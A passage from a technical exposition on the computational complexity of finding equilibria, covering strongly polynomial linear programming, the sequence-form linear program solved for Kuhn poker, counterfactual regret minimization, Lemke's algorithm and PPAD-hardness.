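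An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the number of input numbers, however many digits they have, and its memory use is polynomial in the encoding length. The memory condition rules out repeated squaring. The ellipsoid method is only weakly polynomial because, as Huiberts explains, longer numbers increase the number of operations it performs as well as the time each one takes.

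The search for a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming took more than four decades. Dadush and colleagues trace the formal definition to Nimrod Megiddo, who in 1983 gave such an algorithm for finding a feasible point when each inequality contains at most two variables. Éva Tardos found one for minimum-cost flows in 1985. In 1986, she gave an algorithm for general linear programs whose number of operations depends on the constraint coefficients but not on the objective or the right-hand sides. Steve Smale included the general question in his 1998 list of mathematical problems for the next century.

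Tardos's result applies to best replies in game trees, because the flow equations have only the coefficients 0, 1 and −1 and the payoffs appear only in the objective. It does not apply to the linear programs for equilibria of zero-sum games, because some of the coefficients in their constraints are payoffs.

Later researchers tried interior-point methods, which follow a curve through the inside of the polytope in straight steps. In 2018, Allamigeon, Benchimol, Gaubert and Joswig constructed linear programs on which the standard version needs exponentially many steps. In *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (February 2026), Natura studied paths that may cross the interior instead of following the edges. He proved that short paths of this kind always exist, with a bound on their length that does not depend on the digits. An algorithm that found such paths would have settled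 Smale's question.

On October 20, 2026, Dadush and colleagues still called the problem "an outstanding open question". OpenAI released the strongly polynomial algorithm mentioned in the first section on November 24. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists the algorithm among several recent advances in linear programming.

Encoding length still matters for this algorithm. Multiplying two numbers with a million digits takes longer than multiplying two with ten, so the running time on a real computer depends on their length even if the number of operations doesn't. Keeping intermediate results short is also hard. Dadush and colleagues point out that if each round lengthens the numbers by a constant factor, they can become exponentially long after a polynomial number of rounds.

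### Irrational answers and binary precision

An irrational answer has no finite encoding as a fraction, so a polynomial-time algorithm cannot write it out exactly. The forgetful player's best probability, √2 − 1, is one example, and some three-player games with whole-number payoffs have only irrational Nash equilibria. For such problems, the input includes a precision ε > 0, and the algorithm returns an approximate solution. For example, in an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

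The precision is another number in the input, and its encoding length counts too. Writing ε = 2⁻ᵏ as a fraction takes k + 4 bits, so a polynomial-time algorithm may take time polynomial in k, which is log₂(1/ε). Farina and Pipis distinguish three kinds of guarantee:

| Guarantee | Running time |
|---|---|
| **Polynomial time** | Polynomial in the size of the game and log(1/ε) |
| **Fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS)** | Polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε |
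| **Polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS)** | Polynomial in the size of the game for each fixed ε, but possibly exponential in 1/ε |

Improving the precision ε from one millionth to one trillionth doubles log(1/ε) but multiplies 1/ε by a million. If an algorithm's running time is proportional to 1/ε, a task that took one second now takes more than 11 days. An FPTAS is therefore exponential-time when we measure ε by its bits, though it may be adequate when a precision of 1% is enough.

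Polytopes can also have high precision built into them. Anagnostides and colleagues use a polytope with a short description to approximate x², which lets them turn quadratic payoffs into multilinear ones.

### Succinct games

A succinct game has a description much shorter than its payoff table. One example is a graphical game, in which each player's payoff depends on the strategies of only a few other players. If there are n players with s strategies each, and each player's payoff depends on at most d others, the description needs at most n · sᵈ⁺¹ payoffs, compared with n · sⁿ in the full table.

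Other patterns in the payoffs also save space. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game against every other player and receives the sum of the payoffs. In a symmetric game, all players have the same payoff function, which depends only on the player's own strategy and how many others choose each strategy. For 50 players with two strategies each, these formats need the following numbers of payoffs:

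| Format | Payoffs to write down |
|---|---|
| **Full table** | 56 quadrillion |
| **Polymatrix game** | 9,800 |
| **Graphical game with two neighbours each** | 400 |
| **Symmetric game** | 100 |

The linear program for correlated equilibrium has one unknown for each of the 2⁵⁰ profiles, no matter how short the description is. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2008 that a polynomial-time algorithm still exists if the format has two properties.

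The first condition, polynomial type, requires the number of players and the number of pure strategies per player to be at most polynomial in the length of the description. There may still be exponentially many joint profiles. The game around the table is of polynomial type, since it has 50 players with two strategies each.

The other condition is the polynomial expectation property. It requires that each player's expected payoff can be computed in polynomial time when the players randomize independently with known probabilities. In a graphical game, one multiplies the payoff for each combination of a player's own strategy and the neighbours' strategies by the probability of that combination, then adds the results. For each person around the table, this sum has eight terms.

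Some succinct games lack the expectation property. Suppose n players each choose true or false, and player 1 receives 1 if their choices satisfy a given logical formula and 0 otherwise. Each player has two strategies, so the game has polynomial type, and the payoff for any given profile is easy to compute. But if all players toss fair coins, player 1's expected payoff is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. This expectation is positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so computing it is NP-hard.

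Game trees with perfect recall, by contrast, have the expectation property but not polynomial type. Their expected payoffs are easy to compute, but they can have exponentially many pure plans. Anagnostides and colleagues also list routing games, stochastic games and Colonel Blotto as lacking polynomial type.

Farina and Pipis drop the requirement of polynomial type because their algorithm's running time depends on the dimension of each player's polytope, not on the number of its vertices. They replace the expectation property with a requirement that expected utility gradients can be computed efficiently. For payoff tables and other games whose strategy sets are simplices, their conditions reduce to the original two, and their algorithm becomes a later version of Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's. For game trees, the algorithm computes weaker equilibria than Aumann's.

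### The same matrix as a table and as a circuit

The encoding length of a two-player zero-sum game can depend heavily on the format used to describe it. Suppose each player has 2ᵏ pure strategies, numbered in binary. The full payoff matrix has 4ᵏ entries. One can also describe the game with a Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates that takes the k bits of a row number and the k bits of a column number and outputs the payoff. When k = 30, the full matrix has more than 10¹⁸ entries, but the circuit may need only a few hundred gates if the matrix has a simple enough pattern.

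When the payoff matrix is written out in full, linear programming can find the game's value in polynomial time. The value is the expected payoff when both players play optimally. Joan Feigenbaum, Daphne Koller and Peter Shor proved in 1995 that computing the exact value is EXP-complete when the input is a circuit that computes the matrix entries. This means the problem is among the hardest in EXP, the class of problems solvable in time 2^p(n), where n is the input length and p is a polynomial. Writing out the matrix and solving the linear program solves the circuit version in exponential time, but no algorithm solves it in polynomial time. This does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, because EXP is known to contain problems outside P.

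Part of the difficulty is that an optimal mixed strategy may need a probability for each of exponentially many rows, and the value itself may be a fraction with exponentially many digits. Approximate strategies can be much shorter. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the row player has an optimal mixed strategy. If we draw m rows independently from it and give each draw the weight 1/m, the probability that the new mixture falls short of the value by more than ε against a particular column is at most e^(−2mε²). With 2ᵏ columns, if m is greater than k · ln 2/(2ε²), some choice of m rows gives a mixture that comes within ε of the value against every column. For k = 30 and ε = 0.1, 1,040 draws are enough, even if there are more than a billion rows.

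Lance Fortnow, Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Christopher Umans showed in 2005 that a randomized algorithm with access to a solver for NP problems can construct such approximately optimal strategies in polynomial time when ε is not too small. The problem is still NP-hard, because a circuit can ignore the column number and output 1 exactly when the row number encodes a solution to a 3SAT formula. The value of the game is then 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise.

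### Trees longer than the rules

A game tree is far shorter than its payoff table, but it can be exponentially longer than the rules of the game. Kuhn poker with n cards has n(n − 1) deals and a tree with 9n(n − 1) + 1 nodes, while only the number n changes in the rules. For a million cards, writing n takes 21 bits, but the tree has about 9 trillion nodes. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree can therefore take time exponential in the length of the rules.

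Repetition has a similar effect. If two players choose heads or tails simultaneously for k rounds and see the results after each round, the tree has 4ᵏ terminal positions, or about a trillion for 20 rounds. The tree in the baseball model grew this way even though the continuation depended only on the count of balls and strikes.

In chess, players see every move, and working backwards from the terminal positions solves any finite game tree of this kind in time linear in the size of the tree. The chess tree is much too large for this to be practical. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, for chess on an n × n board, deciding whether a given position is winning is EXP-complete when the input is the position on the board rather than the tree.

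Some games have a finite description but an infinite tree. In a stochastic game, play moves among a finite number of states, partly by chance, and can return to a state any number of times. The game's natural size is the encoding length of its states, moves, probabilities and payoffs. Kalai lists the strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming alongside a polynomial-time algorithm that finds optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games where players see every move.

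## Two-player zero-sum games as linear programs

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 2 wants to minimize player 1's payoff. The value of the game is the largest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee. In sequence form, player 1's expected payoff is xᵀAy, where x and y are the sequence-form strategies of players 1 and 2, and A is the payoff matrix. Player 1 chooses x to maximize the minimum of xᵀAy over y. Because xᵀAy contains products of the unknowns x and y, this problem is not yet a linear program, but linear programming duality can eliminate y.

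### Removing the opponent's strategy

Player 1's strategies satisfy the flow equations Fx = f with x ≥ 0, and player 2's satisfy Ey = e with y ≥ 0.

1. Fix x and let c = Aᵀx. This vector has one entry per sequence of player 2, namely player 1's payoff per unit of probability that player 2 puts on the sequence. Player 2's best reply solves the linear program: minimize c · y subject to Ey = e and y ≥ 0.
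2. The dual of this program has one variable per equation: maximize e · q subject to Eᵀq ≤ c. Every q that satisfies the inequalities gives a lower bound on what player 2 can achieve, because e · q = (Ey) · q = y · (Eᵀq) ≤ y · c for every strategy y. By the strong duality theorem, the best such bound equals the payoff under player 2's best reply.
3. Let x vary again. Since c = Aᵀx is linear in x, the inequalities Eᵀq ≤ Aᵀx are linear in x and q together.

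Adding player 1's own constraints gives the complete program:

maximize e · q subject to Eᵀq ≤ Aᵀx, Fx = f, x ≥ 0.

The vector e is 1 in its first entry and 0 elsewhere, so the objective is the first variable, q₀, which is the payoff that x guarantees. Each other variable q_I belongs to an information set I of player 2. At the optimum, it can be read as the part of player 1's expected payoff that comes from plays through I, if player 2 acts at and after I to minimize it. The inequality for an action at I bounds q_I above by the payoff from plays in which this is player 2's last action, plus the q-variables of player 2's next information sets. Together, the inequalities encode the calculation of player 2's best reply, from the last decisions back to the first.

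Player 2 minimizes p₀ subject to Fᵀp ≥ Ay, Ey = e and y ≥ 0. This linear program is the dual of player 1's, so both have the same optimal value. Any optimal x and any optimal y therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

### The solution of Kuhn poker

For Kuhn poker, the program has 20 variables, 13 for player 1's sequences and 7 for player 2's equations. It has 7 equations and 13 inequalities, apart from the condition that x is nonnegative. The program for the payoff table has 65 variables (the weights of the 64 plans and the guaranteed payoff), one equation and 64 inequalities. With 13 cards, the sequence-form program has 80 variables, 27 equations and 53 inequalities, while the program for the table has about 67 million variables and as many inequalities.

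The value of Kuhn poker is −1/18, so player 1 loses about 5.6 cents per hand on average if the ante is a dollar. One optimal strategy for player 1 is to bet with the king, check with the queen, and bluff by betting with the jack a third of the time. After checking, player 1 calls a bet with the queen two-thirds of the time and always folds the jack. The sequence-form strategy is:

| Card | bet | check | check–fold | check–call |
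|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Queen** | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **King** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each row, bet and check add up to 1, and the last two entries add up to the entry for check, so the flow equations hold. When player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, the two inequalities are

q ≤ (x(jack bet) + x(king bet))/6 and q ≤ (2x(king bet) − 2x(jack bet))/6,

for folding and calling. Both right-hand sides equal 4/18. The next table gives the right-hand sides for all six information sets, in eighteenths:

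| Player 2's position | Check or fold | Bet or call | Largest possible q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack, after a check** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Jack, after a bet** | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| **Queen, after a check** | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Queen, after a bet** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **King, after a check** | −5 | −7 | −7 |
| **King, after a bet** | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The remaining inequality bounds q₀ above by the sum of the other six, which is −1. This strategy therefore guarantees player 1 a payoff of −1/18.

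Player 1 cannot guarantee more, because player 2 has a strategy that limits player 1 to −1/18. Player 2 always bets or calls with the king. With the jack, player 2 bets a third of the time after a check and folds to a bet. With the queen, player 2 checks after a check and calls a bet a third of the time. Player 1's best replies to this strategy contribute −6/18 with the jack, −2/18 with the queen and 7/18 with the king, which again add up to −1/18.

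Player 1 has other optimal strategies. One never opens with a bet. After checking, it always calls with the king, calls with the queen a third of the time and folds the jack. By linearity, every point on the line segment between its sequence-form vector and the earlier one is also optimal.

### Polynomial time

The sequence form takes few bits to write down, so the ellipsoid method solves this program exactly in time polynomial in the encoding length of the tree. The strongly polynomial algorithm of November 2026 does too.

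Koller and Megiddo (1992) based their polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies on a program with one variable for each of player 1's sequences but still one inequality for each of player 2's pure plans. There may be exponentially many inequalities, so the algorithm generated them only as needed. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel (1994) used sequences for both players, which made the program's size linear in the size of the tree and allowed standard software to solve it. Their 1996 extension to games that are not zero-sum, as von Stengel explains, leads to a linear complementarity problem, which has linear constraints and also requires at least one variable in each of certain pairs to be zero. Lemke's algorithm finds a solution, but without a polynomial bound on the running time.

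Generating inequalities as needed also works for polyhedral games without a tree. Suppose that the players' strategy polytopes X and Y have separation oracles and that the payoff is xᵀAy. Player 1 wants the largest v for which some x in X satisfies v ≤ xᵀAt for every vertex t of Y. The ellipsoid method can solve this problem if there is a separation oracle for the pairs (x, v), which one can build as follows:

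1. Use the oracle of X to check whether x lies in X. If it doesn't, return the violated inequality.
2. Use the ellipsoid method with the oracle of Y to find a vertex t that minimizes xᵀAt.
3. If this minimum is below v, return the inequality v ≤ xᵀAt. Otherwise, the pair satisfies all the constraints.

Each vertex of Y has polynomially many bits, so each of these inequalities has a short encoding, however many there are. The running time is therefore polynomial in the dimensions, the facet-complexities of X and Y, and the encoding length of A.

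For example, suppose a builder connects 20 towns with 19 road links and a saboteur destroys one of the 190 possible links. The saboteur gets 1 for destroying a link the builder used and 0 otherwise. The builder has 20¹⁸ possible networks, and describing their polytope takes more than a million inequalities, because every group of towns must have fewer links inside it than towns. But a simple greedy algorithm finds the builder's best reply, and Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver showed how to turn an efficient best-reply algorithm into a separation oracle. In this game, by symmetry, it is optimal for both players to choose uniformly at random. Each link is then in the network with probability 19/190, so the value is 1/10.

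### Play after a mistake

An optimal strategy guarantees the value of the game, but it may fail to punish an opponent's mistakes. Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer noticed this in the solutions the program produced, as did Alex Selby when he analysed a simplified version of Texas Hold'em. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, illustrate it with a game called Guess-the-Ace. Player 1 can end the game at once, with no payment, or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 2 should guess that it isn't. But player 1 never makes the offer in equilibrium, so every strategy of player 2 is optimal. When they solved the game with Gambit, a standard game theory program, it returned a strategy in which player 2 guesses the ace of spades, which is right one time in 52.

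The problem can also arise in positions that occur in normal play. Miltersen and Sørensen added the option of a single raise to Kuhn poker. In the solution Gambit found, player 1 checks with the highest card, player 2 sometimes bluffs with the lowest, and player 1 then calls instead of raising. Raising gains nothing against a sensible opponent, who would fold, but it cannot lose anything and wins more if the opponent calls by mistake.

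Their remedy is to force both players to make every move with a small probability. For a small ε > 0, each sequence of d moves must have a sequence-form probability of at least εᵈ. In Guess-the-Ace, player 1 then has to make the offer occasionally, which makes the right guess strictly better for player 2. The bounds are linear, so the problem is still a linear program. For all sufficiently small ε, the same choice of basic variables (the variables that the simplex method solves for at a vertex) is optimal, and one can let ε go to 0 in the resulting formulas. The limit is an equilibrium in which players respond optimally to past mistakes and use no dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

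A suitable ε has polynomially many bits, so this equilibrium also takes polynomial time to compute. But ε can have more digits than the entire description of the game. For practical use, Miltersen and Sørensen keep ε as a symbol and run the simplex method on polynomials in ε. The simplex method can take exponential time in the worst case. On the poker game with a raise, their preliminary program took 6 seconds with exact fractions, while Gambit's procedure for this kind of equilibrium took 75 seconds with rounded numbers.

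### Rhode Island Hold'em

In 1997, Koller and Pfeffer reported solving poker games with up to 140,000 nodes. In 2005, Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used the sequence-form program to solve Rhode Island Hold'em, whose tree has 3.1 billion nodes. In this game, each player gets one private card from a full deck, followed by two shared cards, with three rounds of betting.

Written out directly, the program would have had 91,224,226 rows and as many columns. Gilpin and Sandholm first merged situations that differ only in ways that cannot affect play. For example, before the first shared card appears, the suit of a player's jack doesn't matter. If the shared card is a heart, the jack of hearts could make a flush, but the other three jacks are still interchangeable. Gilpin and Sandholm proved that an equilibrium of the reduced game can be converted into an equilibrium of the original, so this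 step involves no approximation.

| | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| **Rows** | 91,224,226 | 1,237,238 |
| **Columns** | 91,224,226 | 1,237,238 |

An interior-point solver needed a little over a week and about 25 gigabytes of memory for the smaller program.

Texas Hold'em is far larger, with about 3 × 10¹⁷ positions even in its two-player version with fixed bet sizes. In 2003, Darse Billings and colleagues used linear programming to solve simplified versions of this game with roughly ten million positions each. Unlike the merging in Rhode Island Hold'em, these simplifications lost information, so an optimal strategy for the simplified game need not be optimal in the real one.

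### Counterfactual regret minimization

Memory has been the main obstacle to solving larger linear programs. Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen report in *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games* that interior-point solvers can need several orders of magnitude more memory than it takes to represent the game. Most researchers therefore use iterative methods for large games, which start with arbitrary strategies and improve them by traversing the game tree repeatedly.

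The best-known of these methods is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. In its basic form, CFR keeps a running total, called the regret, for every action at every information set. Each pass has three steps:

1. For each information set I and action a, compute the payoff that the player would expect from trying to reach I and then choosing a, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent allow I to be reached.
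2. Subtract the corresponding payoff under the player's current strategy at I, and add the difference to the regret of a.
3. In the next pass, choose each action at I with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, choose all actions with equal probability.

Suppose both players of Kuhn poker start by choosing each action with probability 1/2. Player 1 has the queen, checks, and faces a bet. Player 2 has the jack or the king, and each case has a weight of 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/12. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for a weighted total of 0. Folding loses 1 in both cases, for a weighted total of −1/6. The current strategy gets the average of these totals, −1/12, so the regret is 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. In the second pass, player 1 always calls with the queen.

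The strategy in any single pass can be far from optimal, but the average over all passes approaches an optimal strategy. To see why, let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the sequence-form strategies over T passes. A player's average regret is how much more per pass the player would have earned with the best fixed strategy. If w is player 1's average payoff over the passes, the average regrets are

r₁ = max xᵀAȳ − w and r₂ = w − min x̄ᵀAy,

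with the maximum over all strategies x and the minimum over all strategies y. Adding them eliminates w, so max xᵀAȳ − min x̄ᵀAy = r₁ + r₂. Neither player can then gain more than r₁ + r₂ by deviating from the averages. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that small regrets at the individual information sets keep r₁ and r₂ small, and that both shrink at least as fast as a constant times 1/√T. The averages must be of sequence-form vectors, not of behaviour probabilities.

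### Precision and memory

To reach a precision of ε, basic CFR may need a number of passes proportional to 1/ε². Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2025), in *Better Regularization for Sequential Decision Spaces*, describe first-order methods, which use gradients of the payoff and need a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε. Interior-point and ellipsoid methods need a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), and at high enough precision one can round their result to an exact solution. These bounds imply very different costs for improving the precision from 1% to 0.01%:

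| Method | Steps grow with | Increase in steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Interior-point or ellipsoid method** | log(1/ε) | 2 times |
| **Fast first-order methods** | 1/ε | 100 times |
| **Basic CFR** | 1/ε² | 10,000 times |

Despite these bounds, Farina and colleagues point out that none of the best-known poker programs of the 2010s used the linear program. Building it and running a standard solver on it takes too much computation for games of that size. An iterative method needs only the gradients Ay and Aᵀx, which a program can compute by walking through the tree without storing A, or estimate from randomly chosen parts of it.

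In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant called CFR+ to find a nearly exact solution to two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Even after they merged equivalent situations, the game had more than 10¹³ information sets. Against an opponent who exploits it as well as possible, their strategy falls short of the game's value by about a thousandth of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). An exact solution would be worth little more to people playing for money.

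First-order methods have also become faster. They penalize large changes in strategy at each iteration, and the form of the penalty determines how large a step they can safely take. Earlier convergence bounds for game trees contained a factor that doubled with every additional level of a player's decisions. Farina and colleagues found an entropy-based penalty that avoids this doubling and improves the bound by a factor of 2^(D+2), where D is the number of levels (4,096 for ten levels). Each step still takes time linear in the number of sequences. The new penalty also performed better in their experiments.

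Some methods use only best replies, which is useful for polytopes like the road builder's, where a best reply is easy to find and most other operations are not. Chakrabarti and colleagues gave such a method for zero-sum polyhedral games. The number of best replies it needs is proportional to (1/ε) · log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for the best earlier methods.

For some methods, the latest strategies converge, not just the averages. Piliouras, Sim and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Ascent in Network Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games*, cite results for two-player trees where the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step. The number of steps then grows only with log(1/ε), as in exact methods, but the factor depends on the game and may be very close to 1.

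Linear programming has become more competitive too. Zhang and Sandholm (2020) reduced its memory use by factoring the payoff matrix into much sparser matrices. Kuhn poker with 1,000 cards illustrates how this can work. When the players compare cards, player 1's payoff depends only on who has the higher card. For each card player 2 might hold, the direct formula adds up 999 terms, one for each card player 1 might hold, which makes 999,000 coefficients for one course of betting. Adding variables for the running totals of player 1's probabilities, from the lowest card up, reduces this to a few terms per card, or about 6,000 coefficients in total. On poker endgames, Zhang and Sandholm found that commercial-style linear programming solvers could then compete with modern variants of CFR, even those designed specifically for poker, and also compute exact solutions.

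## Nash equilibria in games that are not zero-sum

In a casino's poker room, the house usually takes a cut of each pot, so the players' payoffs do not add up to zero. The linear program for zero-sum games is based on player 2 wanting to minimize player 1's payoff, so it no longer finds an equilibrium if player 2 has a separate payoff xᵀBy. But each player's best reply is still the solution of a linear program, and we can combine the optimality conditions of both programs.

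### Equilibrium conditions for two players

As before, player 1's strategies satisfy Fx = f and x ≥ 0, and player 2's satisfy Ey = e and y ≥ 0.

1. Against y, player 1 maximizes x · Ay. The dual program is to minimize f · p subject to Fᵀp ≥ Ay.
2. For every such p, f · p = x · Fᵀp ≥ x · Ay. By strong duality, x is a best reply exactly when some p makes the two sides equal, so that x · (Fᵀp − Ay) = 0.
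3. Neither x nor Fᵀp − Ay has negative entries, so their inner product is zero only if at least one of them is zero in each position. A sequence can therefore have positive probability only if its inequality in Fᵀp ≥ Ay holds with equality.
4. In the same way, y is a best reply to x exactly when some q satisfies Eᵀq ≥ Bᵀx and y · (Eᵀq − Bᵀx) = 0.

These conditions form a linear complementarity problem. Each complementary pair consists of a sequence's probability and the slack in that sequence's inequality. Von Stengel notes that the conditions characterize equilibria for any two polytopes written in this form.

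In one of his examples, player 1 can stay out, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 4, or go in. Player 2 then picks l or r, and player 1 picks S or T without seeing player 2's choice:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **S** | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |
| **T** | 2, 0 | 5, 2 |

Let p₁ and p₂ be the dual variables of player 1's two information sets, and q₁ that of player 2's. Apart from the inequalities for the empty sequences, the conditions are

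p₁ ≥ 3 (out), p₁ ≥ p₂ (in),

p₂ ≥ 6y(r) (S), p₂ ≥ 2y(l) + 5y(r) (T),

q₁ ≥ x(S) (l), q₁ ≥ 2x(T) (r).

One solution is x(S) = 2/3, x(T) = 1/3, y(l) = 1/3 and y(r) = 2/3, with p₁ = p₂ = 4 and q₁ = 2/3. Only the inequality for "out" is strict, and "out" has probability 0. There are also equilibria in which player 1 stays out because player 2 threatens to play l with probability at least 2/3, a threat that player 2 never has to carry out.

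The complementarity problem is about the same size as the game tree. For 13-card poker with a house cut, it has 53 sequence variables and 27 dual variables for each player, or 160 in total. The same problem for the full payoff table has about 134 million variables.

### Lemke's path

In *Efficient computation of equilibria for extensive two person games* (1996), Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel used an algorithm that Carlton Lemke had published in 1965 to find Nash equilibria using the sequence form. The older Lemke–Howson algorithm, which works on payoff tables, starts by dropping the complementarity condition of one pure strategy. Von Stengel explains that this step does not carry over to the sequence form, because a pure strategy there involves several sequences.

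Lemke's algorithm adds a variable z₀ that relaxes many conditions at once, starts from an obvious solution, and follows a path of solutions until z₀ reaches 0. In a later version by von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, z₀ is the probability with which each player must follow a fixed starting strategy, and the player chooses freely otherwise. When z₀ = 1 the players have no choice, and when z₀ = 0 they play the original game.

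Suppose that in the example both players start by choosing every action with probability 1/2. The path then consists of three straight pieces between these points:

| z₀ | out | S | T | l | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **2/3** | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **2/3** | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **0** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

At the start, T and r are the best replies, so as z₀ falls, the players put the freed probability on those moves. When z₀ reaches 2/3, r is so likely that S and T give player 1 the same payoff. Then z₀ stays constant while player 1 shifts probability from T to S, until player 2 is indifferent between l and r. On the last piece, each player keeps the other indifferent while z₀ falls to 0. In other games, z₀ can also rise for a while.

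Each piece of the path is an edge of a polyhedron, and the algorithm moves along it by a pivot, as in the simplex method. At each bend, both members of some complementary pair are zero, because a used move has just dropped to probability 0 or an unused move has just become optimal. The algorithm then increases the member that was already zero. Each bend has exactly one way in and one way out, so the path never returns to an earlier point. There are finitely many vertices, so the path must end. The strategies stay inside bounded polytopes, so the path cannot go to infinity and must end at z₀ = 0. In the 1996 version, the extra column had no such interpretation, and the proof of termination was very technical.

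The starting point can determine which equilibrium the path reaches. If the starting strategies have player 2 choosing l 90% of the time and player 1 choosing S more than twice as often as T, the path leads straight to the equilibrium in which player 1 stays out.

Gambit uses Lemke's algorithm on the sequence form for two-player trees. In experiments, the number of pivots has been about equal to the dimension of the matrix. But according to *Imitation Games and Computation*, Morris constructed examples in 1994 in which the Lemke path is exponentially long from every starting point. Savani and von Stengel used similar methods in 2006 to construct payoff tables on which the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponentially long.

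### Short exact equilibria and membership in PPAD

The complementarity conditions also imply that some equilibrium is rational and has encoding length polynomial in that of the game. Once we guess which member of each pair is zero, the remaining conditions are linear. Every polyhedral game has an equilibrium, so at least one guess leaves a nonempty polyhedron, and by the facet-complexity lemma this polyhedron has a vertex with polynomially many bits. The argument works for every two-player polyhedral game with explicit rational inequalities, but it doesn't give a fast algorithm because the number of guesses doubles with each pair.

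Lemke's path also shows that the problem is in PPAD, whose model problem is to find another end of a path in a huge network. The points of the network are the vertices that satisfy all complementarity conditions except possibly one, and pivots link them. PPAD requires each link to have a direction, which is given by the signs of certain determinants. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) explains this for the Lemke–Howson path.

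A program can compute a vertex's neighbours with one pivot on numbers of polynomial length, so the problem is in PPAD when its size is measured by the tree's encoding length. If we first converted the tree to a payoff table, we would show membership only relative to the table's size.

*PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general way to prove membership in PPAD. The class can also be defined through exact fixed points of functions computed by piecewise linear circuits, which add, subtract, take maxima and minima, and multiply by constants. Such a circuit computes a continuous function, but a best reply can jump from one vertex to another when the opponent's strategy changes slightly. The paper therefore uses a component with auxiliary inputs and outputs that is guaranteed to return an optimal solution only when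 the auxiliary outputs equal the auxiliary inputs, as they do at every fixed point. In a two-player polyhedral game, the gradients Ay and Bᵀx are linear, so a piecewise linear circuit can compute them and pass them to the component. The usual existence proof, which looks for a fixed point of the best replies, then becomes a proof of membership in PPAD.

### Why a short description does not make the problem easy

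Simplices are polytopes, so every payoff table is a polyhedral game. A table with m rows and n columns can also be written as a tree with 1 + m + mn nodes, in which player 2 has a single information set. A fast algorithm for two-player trees would therefore solve payoff tables quickly too.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for games given as payoff tables with several players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players in 2006. Their proofs use games that do arithmetic with the players' probabilities. Suppose players A, B and C each choose 0 or 1, and choose 1 with probabilities a, b and c. A fourth player, D, gets an expected payoff of c for choosing 1 and a + b for choosing 0. C wants to choose differently from D.

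- If c were larger than a + b, D would choose 1, so C would choose 0 and c would be 0, a contradiction.
- If c were smaller than both a + b and 1, D would choose 0, so C would choose 1 and c would be 1, again a contradiction.

In equilibrium, c is therefore the smaller of a + b and 1. Similar groups of players can carry out other operations, and together these groups can simulate a circuit whose fixed points are hard to find. In the last step, two players take over the decisions of all these players.

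Etessami (2014) points out in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* that this hardness and the 1996 result together make the problem PPAD-complete for two-player trees with perfect recall. The sequence form avoids an exponential blow-up, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for general payoffs.

The hardness applies to finding any equilibrium at all. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that finding one with the largest total payoff is NP-hard even for two-player games given as payoff tables.

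### Poker for three

With three players, each gradient contains products of two opponents' unknown probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions are no longer linear. Nash's 1951 paper includes a three-player poker game in which these conditions give irrational equilibrium probabilities. Each player antes 1 and holds a high or a low card with equal probability, independently of the others. The players take turns to pass or open with a bet of 1. Once someone opens, the others call or fold. The players with the best hands among those who bet share the pot, and if nobody opens, the players take back their antes.

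In equilibrium, players call with a high card and fold with a low one. Player 1 never opens with a low card, and player 3 always opens with a high one. The other probabilities are:

| Decision | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 opens with a high card** | α = (21 − √321)/10 | 0.308 |
| **Player 2 opens with a high card** | (5 − 2α)/(5 + α) | 0.826 |
| **Player 2 opens with a low card** | (4α − 1)/(5 + α) | 0.044 |
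| **Player 3 opens with a low card** | (5α + 1)/4 | 0.635 |

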